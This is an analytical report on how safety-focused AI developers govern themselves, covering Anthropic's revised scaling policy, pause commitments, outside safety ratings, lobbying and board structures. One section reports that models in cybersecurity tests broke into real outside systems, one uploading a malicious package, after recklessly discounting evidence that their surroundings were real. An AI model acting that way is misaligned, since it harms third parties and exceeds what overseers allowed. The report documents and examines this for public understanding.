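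The rewritten policy added a roadmap of public safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is continuing anyway. The roadmap's goals are not binding, although Anthropic credited the old policy's binding rules with pushing staff to build better protections. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal almost three months early when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. But Anthropic set that goal itself and was also the one to judge that it had been met.

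### Honest revision or broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was dropping an implied promise to pause as needed to keep risks low. Many people had understood that promise as binding, and some critics called the change a betrayal. One recalled Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the promise.

Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They pointed out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if rivals did not match them. They thought that if the company was unlikely to pause in practice, it was better to admit this than to keep the promise and use the exception. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened the protections already in place. Their main criticisms were that the change made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, and that other developers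 might copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to judge its own models leniently, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could require expensive protections or a pause. Anthropic now has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, so it is more likely to be honest, but an admission now also does less to protect people.

Anthropic's dual role as a safety-focused organization and a frontier developer explains much of this episode. An institute that only studied other companies' models would never have had to choose between keeping a promise to pause and staying at the frontier. However, an ordinary developer might never have made the promise, and the rules made Anthropic build protections that other companies later imitated.

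### The commitments about competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then wait until it has made a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then wait until it has contained the risk at least as well as they have.

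The appendix leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. One careless rival releases Anthropic from the second promise, even if all the others are careful. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better protections if they cost about the same, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

Under the 2024 policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with strong protections and could weaken them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker protections and promises stronger ones if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. AI developers keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic will often lack strong evidence either way. That uncertainty now leaves the weaker protections in place, whereas under the 2024 policy it would have preserved the stronger ones.

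Both promised delays also depend on Anthropic's definition of "highly capable". In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. For example, if the computing power and efficiency behind AI normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubling would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

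Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that AI must raise the overall rate of progress to meet the threshold. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI brought it back up to ninefold, AI would have doubled the speed of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that progress would probably continue at the same rate in such a case instead of accelerating. This reasoning is coherent, but it was the second time in five months that the company had revised a threshold that could require it to delay its own models.

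### When a lone pause makes things worse

Whether a careful developer does harm by pausing alone depends on how dangerous its own model is, how dangerous its rivals' models are and how much ground it loses. Suppose that a careful developer has a 50% chance of building a decisive AI system before its one rival. Call this chance p, and call its chance after a pause q. Its own system would cause a disaster with probability a if it carried on and a′ if it paused to improve its protections. The rival's system would cause one with probability r, or r′ if the careful developer paused. The overall risk is

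pa + (1 − p)r if it carries on, and qa′ + (1 − q)r′ if it pauses

The table uses invented numbers, with r at 20% throughout.

| Situation | a | a′ | q | r′ | Risk if it carries on | Risk if it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| The rival loses the benefit of its research | 10% | 5% | 30% | 22% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| The pause is short and costs little ground | 10% | 5% | 45% | 20% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
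| The rival feels less pressure and takes more care | 10% | 5% | 30% | 18% | 15.0% | 14.1% |
| Its own protections are badly behind | 20% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 20.0% | 15.5% |

Anthropic's argument holds in the first two rows. It fails in the last row because a developer whose model is as dangerous as its rival's does not benefit the world by finishing first. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise, which applied when protections were inadequate, when *a* is likely to be high. Anthropic could reply that its unfinished protections would still be better than its rivals', which may be true, but it would need to show this each time.

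The argument also sets no upper limit on risk. In the starting case, if a pause would halve the developer's own risk, continuing is better whenever its current risk is below about 11%. If the rival's risk doubles to 40%, that threshold rises to about 23%. Two developers could each use the other's recklessness to justify their own, and both would be reasoning correctly from what they expected the other to do.

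Anthropic's rules make it somewhat harder to use rivals' behavior as an excuse for proceeding. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the Risk Report must be approved by both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also compare its protections with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the reasoning visible, but Anthropic's own employees make the comparison.

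The calculation assumes the race has a single winner and leaves out what governments might learn from a pause. Williams and Freund argued that a company that stopped work because it thought its own model was too dangerous would send a much stronger warning than one that published a worrying report and carried on. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that developers should establish a way to slow down together, and repeated its warning that slowing down alone could backfire.

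### The delay of November 2026

Five months later, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to better secure the model and control its behavior. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

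Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, described the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The gap is also consistent with Anthropic's view that a developer can safely restrain itself more when its rivals have to do the same.

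Researchers who modeled these steps expected modest effects. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both papers' estimates rely on the same group's model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

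The mathematician Olle Häggström considered the offer almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. But the delay does require some sacrifice from Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which would be a larger sacrifice because it would postpone sales.

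The delay also weakens Anthropic's case for dropping its promise. A developer that can voluntarily accept a six-week delay could have kept a binding promise to pause for a similarly limited time whenever its protections fell behind.

### Limits on a model and on the military

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software first, and offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic lost some sales, but it could charge these organizations later, and a cyberattack using its model would have been expensive. A purely commercial developer might therefore have made the same decision, but the case shows how a company with a leading model can help others prepare for a danger before it spreads.

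The dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis in the same week that Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million and allowed most military uses of its models, but not mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of February 27, 2026. When Amodei refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contractors' work for the Pentagon.

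Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI in either way, that existing law already protected Americans from unlawful surveillance, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its models during a conflict. The government has a good democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. However, this is a better reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier than to punish Anthropic.

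Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on March 26 after finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a second case. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the government's actions were legal.

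Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, which makes its refusal the clearest case in which it risked money for a principle. The refusal supports the argument that building frontier AI gives a safety-focused developer influence, because an institute without a model would have had nothing to refuse. But within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. If those limits are weaker in practice, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the military. The refusal also brought publicity, and Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

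Amodei cites such choices as evidence for what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts staff and customers and its competitors copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

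The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that rivals then copy both the precautions and the speed. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that this is a bad trade if even the best precautions are far from adequate. He described Anthropic's record as mixed, saying that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

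### Security tests that reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

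In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended, rather than blaming the error alone. The models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they were doing in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

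These findings are in tension with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. They do not contradict it, because the report concerned catastrophes and the break-ins were much smaller. Anthropic listed as a limitation of the report that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. In the break-ins, the models instead mistook real systems for part of a test.

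The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic warns in the RSP that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind such assessments and could manipulate the evidence. If a developer relied on its own model to check its safety case, both the developer and the model would then have a conflict of interest.

Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, so Anthropic's dual role does not explain the break-ins well. Anthropic was running tests that any serious safety body would want to run, and an outside tester could have made the same configuration error. The dual role matters more for the investigation, because Anthropic decided what counted as reckless or as concealment. Its findings were unflattering, which makes them more believable, but outsiders still need access to the records to check whether it missed anything.

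### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The same day, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, had condemned it for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Investors were therefore buying shares in a company that was moving toward automated AI research, which its own policy treated as a serious danger.

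Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) that it is a public benefit corporation with a "novel" structure. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust can elect most of the directors, while a company owned by the founders controls just over half the votes on other matters.

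Investors have been warned that safety might cost them money. But the duty described in Anthropic's prospectus requires directors to balance safety with stockholders' returns, which does not put safety first. It allows them to weigh those returns even when they decide safety and security questions, whereas OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in such decisions. The duty protects Anthropic's directors if they accept a loss for the sake of safety, but it does not require them to do so.

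Public investors can also see revenue every quarter, which in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would strengthen the reward for capability work. Securities law partly offsets this, because investors and regulators can sue a company that misleads investors about its safety practices.

The stock market initially reacted favorably. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026), *AI*, wrote that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before Amodei's essay, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or hoped that new laws would slow Anthropic's rivals too. They may also have judged, as Häggström did, that the company was giving up very little.

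## Comparisons across AI developers

Only evidence from several companies can show whether safety-focused developers are more careful than ordinary ones, or whether they make the rest of the industry more careful. The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic are not enough to answer either question.

### How outside raters score developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential risks, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the results on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

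In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on their text alone. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. Their 65 criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and a company that says it "may consider" a precaution scores lower than one that promises it. They rated the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its promise to pause.

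Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether sixteen companies had kept promises they made in 2023 and 2024. They turned eight broad commitments, such as protecting models from theft, into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
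|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Not rated |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 18% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | Not rated | 18% | 66.7% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three ratings. If a safety mission made no difference, they would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the first two places among nine companies. But the three results are not independent, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

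The lead is also small in places. In Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 questions, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, or roughly seven per company, so a gap of one or two questions means little. Only Google and Inflection passed the question on whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams.

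Companies without a safety mission also varied widely in the same study, with scores from 13% for Apple to 77% for Google. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Having a large AI business and taking part in industry safety work may therefore matter more than a company's founding purpose.

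The results for xAI suggest that a founder's concern about AI is not enough to ensure strong safety practices. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared the technology, and he has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releases.

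### What the scores reward

All three ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the institute's December 2025 index to 0.65 in July 2026, the first time xAI didn't return the institute's survey. Some of that fall may reflect the missing response, although reviewers also criticized xAI because its chatbot had produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

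Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute itself: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. A careful developer could decline to do either.

The grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, because they draw on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that have published no safety framework, got a C-, just below the C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D-. Anthropic still came first with a B-. Disclosure therefore seems to exaggerate the differences between some companies, but it does not explain all of Anthropic's lead.

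A developer can also get credit for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft framework's thresholds for cyberattack ability, and the final version, which came out a month later, omitted them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

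A company's average score can stay almost the same even when its safety commitments change in important ways. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the institute's July 2025 index, 2.67 that December and 2.66 in July 2026. Between the last two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The score is built from 37 indicators, so dropping one commitment has little effect on it, even if that commitment matters most in an emergency.

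The graders for the 2026 index were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, Robert Trager of Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But Encode co-sponsored two California AI safety bills, and one indicator judges how companies respond to such laws. The institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn also led Anthropic's first investment round. Neither fact shows bias, and the reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work and its retreat from pausing. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one or two graders changed the companies' ranking.

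SaferAI disclosed a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's rating with 24%.

The 2026 index is based on evidence gathered before the summer's disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real systems during tests. Those companies hold the top four places, which shows that a developer can score relatively well and still have serious containment failures. This does not show that lower-ranked developers are safer, since a company that tests less will discover fewer failures.

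### How safety frameworks spread

A careful developer's influence could matter more than its own precautions if rivals copy it, and safety frameworks are the best example. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

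Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are among the twelve companies, so the practice spread well beyond companies with a safety mission. Williams and Freund say that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. These frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws can bind developers that would not have followed Anthropic by choice.

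Judging by the dates, governments seem to have done much of the persuading. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before the Seoul promise, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that made the promise but published nothing, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and France's Mistral. Anthropic's example showed governments that such a document was possible, which probably made it easier for them to ask for one, but the idea came from METR, which does not build frontier AI.

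Companies were also slower to adopt the more demanding commitments. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven planned to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by using provisions that already exist.

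Weaker commitments can spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for when rivals are careless in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one in April 2025. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had established a durable alternative. The companies may have copied one another, or each may have responded to the same competition.

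### Whether safety-focused developers sped up the race

The early history of chatbots is the best evidence on whether a safety-focused developer speeds up its rivals. Google demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 but did not release it, partly because it might say false or offensive things. Two of LaMDA's engineers left in frustration and founded Character.AI. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and spent more than six months testing it. So in the autumn of 2022, all three companies were holding back powerful models.

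On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an older and weaker model than GPT-4. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. The New York Times reported that they planned to speed up safety reviews and accept more risk. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch, according to the Times. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

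Google had held off releasing a chatbot for eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, then released a competitor in less than four months. This compares the same company before and after ChatGPT, so it is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI made an ordinary rival less cautious.

OpenAI's defenders can argue that someone else would soon have released a chatbot like ChatGPT. Meta released a chatbot in August 2022 and Character.AI opened one to the public in September, though neither provoked the reaction from Google that ChatGPT did. The basic methods were public, and several companies had the money and staff to use them. ChatGPT probably started an inevitable race early, but nobody can say whether it was three months early or two years early.

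By not releasing Claude in the spring of 2022, Anthropic can have delayed the AI race by at most about eight months, assuming a release would have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT later did. If the weaker Claude of that time would have attracted little attention, waiting caused no delay. Mallaby's history also suggests that a false rumor about Anthropic made OpenAI hurry, and that would have shortened any delay.

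Some of Anthropic's sympathizers objected when it released Claude. In *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the company's 2023 essay, a commenter thought the release would only intensify an arms race and said that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, Anthropic should say so. In a parallel discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, another commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at "the actual front of the pack", to avoid speeding up the race.

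That is a second-hand account of one employee's view, but if that view was company policy, Anthropic later abandoned it. By April 2026 Anthropic had Mythos, whose hacking ability the Future of Life Institute called unprecedented. Although access was limited, rivals could see that such ability was possible.

Safety-focused developers also train people who may later compete with them. Three of the nine companies in the 2026 index have founders who came from OpenAI or DeepMind: Anthropic, Musk's xAI, and Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, worked at DeepMind. The index ranks Anthropic first, xAI seventh and Mistral last. Mensch has called the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor" and warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". He would probably have worked on AI without DeepMind, so DeepMind isn't responsible for everything Mistral does. But a safety-focused developer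 can't be sure that people who leave with its expertise will keep its concern for safety.

### Positions and spending on AI laws

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in their advice to lawmakers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on disasters caused by the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that Congress, not individual states, should regulate such risks.

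Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to sue over weak precautions before harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted many of its requests, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower bill about disclosure, which Newsom signed.

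The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described Anthropic's policy engagement as generally positive. They criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53 before embracing state laws as a route to national rules, and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They called Google "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between its political conduct and Demis Hassabis's public warnings. xAI was silent on most policy questions despite Musk's support for SB 1047.

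Safety-focused developers and their leaders have also funded political groups on opposing sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta, which has no safety mission, planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year, according to The New York Times.

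The newer AI companies once spent far less than Meta on ordinary lobbying. In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying across all subjects.

Anthropic's support for regulation could also serve its own interests. Mensch argues that large companies exaggerate existential risks to win rules that keep smaller competitors out. That argument fits SB 53 poorly, because the bill's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic may still benefit from rules that require its largest rivals to do what it already does. Even so, a company that wanted only to avoid legal risk would have had little reason to endorse the bill.

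Two developers with similar founding purposes took opposite sides on the same bills, so lawmakers can't infer from a company's mission whether its advice serves the public. They can compare its stated goals with the bills it supports and the campaigns its leaders fund.

### Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Two newer organizations have tried to do safety work without the commercial pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic face. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI far more capable than people, so that their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

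In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, SSI has no customers or quarterly sales to reward capability work, but it does have investors. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when it was valued at $32 billion, and its investors will profit only if it eventually succeeds. Its founders also said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. SSI could add to the race even without releasing anything, because rivals have to guess how close it is to superintelligence.

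SSI has had difficulty staying apart from its competitors. In 2025, Meta tried to buy it and, after Sutskever refused, hired its chief executive, Gross, whom Sutskever then replaced. That November, when SSI still had no product, Sutskever said in an interview that it might release AI gradually after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. None of the three ratings covers SSI, and it has published little about its work, so outsiders have almost no evidence on whether having no customers has made it safer.

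In June 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors who included Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. That was roughly 1% of what SSI had raised. LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true without pursuing goals of its own. Scientist AI could estimate the chance that an action proposed by another company's AI agent would cause harm, and the action would be blocked if that chance was too high.

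LawZero planned to start with models that other organizations had made freely available, which avoids the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. In January 2026, it announced a board and an advisory council to help keep it to its mission. Like the separate safety body in the economic example, it could do more with access to the best models. LawZero also cannot make developers use its system, so its effect on safety will depend on whether companies adopt it or governments require something like it.

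## Boards, trusts and charters as safeguards

Unlike an outside group such as LawZero, a developer's own board can stop a release, and so can any committee or trust with enough legal control over the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on such bodies to protect their missions from commercial pressure, and DeepMind's founders spent years trying to create one.

An oversight body is generally a stronger safeguard if it can stop a release, its members do not gain from the company's success, it can get information without management's help, it has its own staff, and the people it checks cannot remove or overrule its members. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff did well on most of these criteria, but they depended on the reactor developers for research, and the commissioners could overrule them.

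### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic and the company that OpenAI's foundation controls are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders, but a PBC's directors must also consider its public benefit and the people its conduct affects. The law does not specify how much weight to give each.

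The difference between a public benefit corporation (PBC) and an ordinary company is clearest when someone offers to buy it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors had to sell even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered more than the price.

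Courts rarely have grounds to second-guess how a PBC's directors balance competing interests. Under the statute, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read and discussed a safety report would probably pass this test whether it delayed the model or released it anyway.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 846.8 million Anthropic shares were about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. At the offering price of $83,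 a 2% stake would be worth about $28 billion. Because Anthropic is now listed, investors who together hold about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at that price, can sue.

Stockholders are an odd choice to enforce a duty to the public, since most of them bought their shares to make money. Someone who fears a disaster could buy a $2 million stake to sue, but someone harmed by a model could not use this rule without owning shares. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but Delaware does not require an outsider to check the report. Since 2020, if the board proposes turning a PBC into an ordinary company, a simple majority of the voting power has been enough to approve the change, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

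Because the law leaves so much to the directors, a developer's caution depends heavily on who chooses them.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to limit their owner's power from the start. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. The board met in 2015, with Musk attending, but soon lapsed. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months after the meeting.

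DeepMind's founders then asked for more independence, first as a separate company under Google's new parent, Alphabet, and later under a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. According to the Journal, a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

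DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google owned it and covered its losses. DeepMind spent about £717 million in 2019, so the $1 billion that Reid Hoffman had pledged would have paid for little more than a year of independence. Google also had good reason to object to giving up control of a company it had bought and still had to fund.

An independent DeepMind might not have been much more accountable, since its founders would probably have helped choose its directors. But the failure to gain independence shows that founders have more leverage before a sale, when they can refuse to sell unless the buyer accepts their conditions. DeepMind's founders negotiated the 2014 agreement while they still had this leverage, but they had no effective way to enforce it.

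### OpenAI's profit cap and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's founders kept a nonprofit in charge when they started taking investors' money in 2019. They created a "capped-profit" company in which the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

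The cap reduced investors' interest in reckless plans only if the possible profits were enormous. Suppose a careful plan would certainly return 20 times an investor's money, while a risky one has a 10% chance of returning 300 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the risky plan returns 30 times the investment on average, so investors prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 10 times on average, so they prefer the careful plan. But if the risky plan instead has a 50% chance of returning 60 times the investment, it returns 30 times on average with or without the cap, and investors still prefer it.

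In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not remove it. On November 17, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

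The directors had the legal power they needed, but the company depended on its staff, and on Microsoft for money and chips. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if a collapse had ended the work, but Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, who would probably have continued it at a company with no duty to put the mission first.

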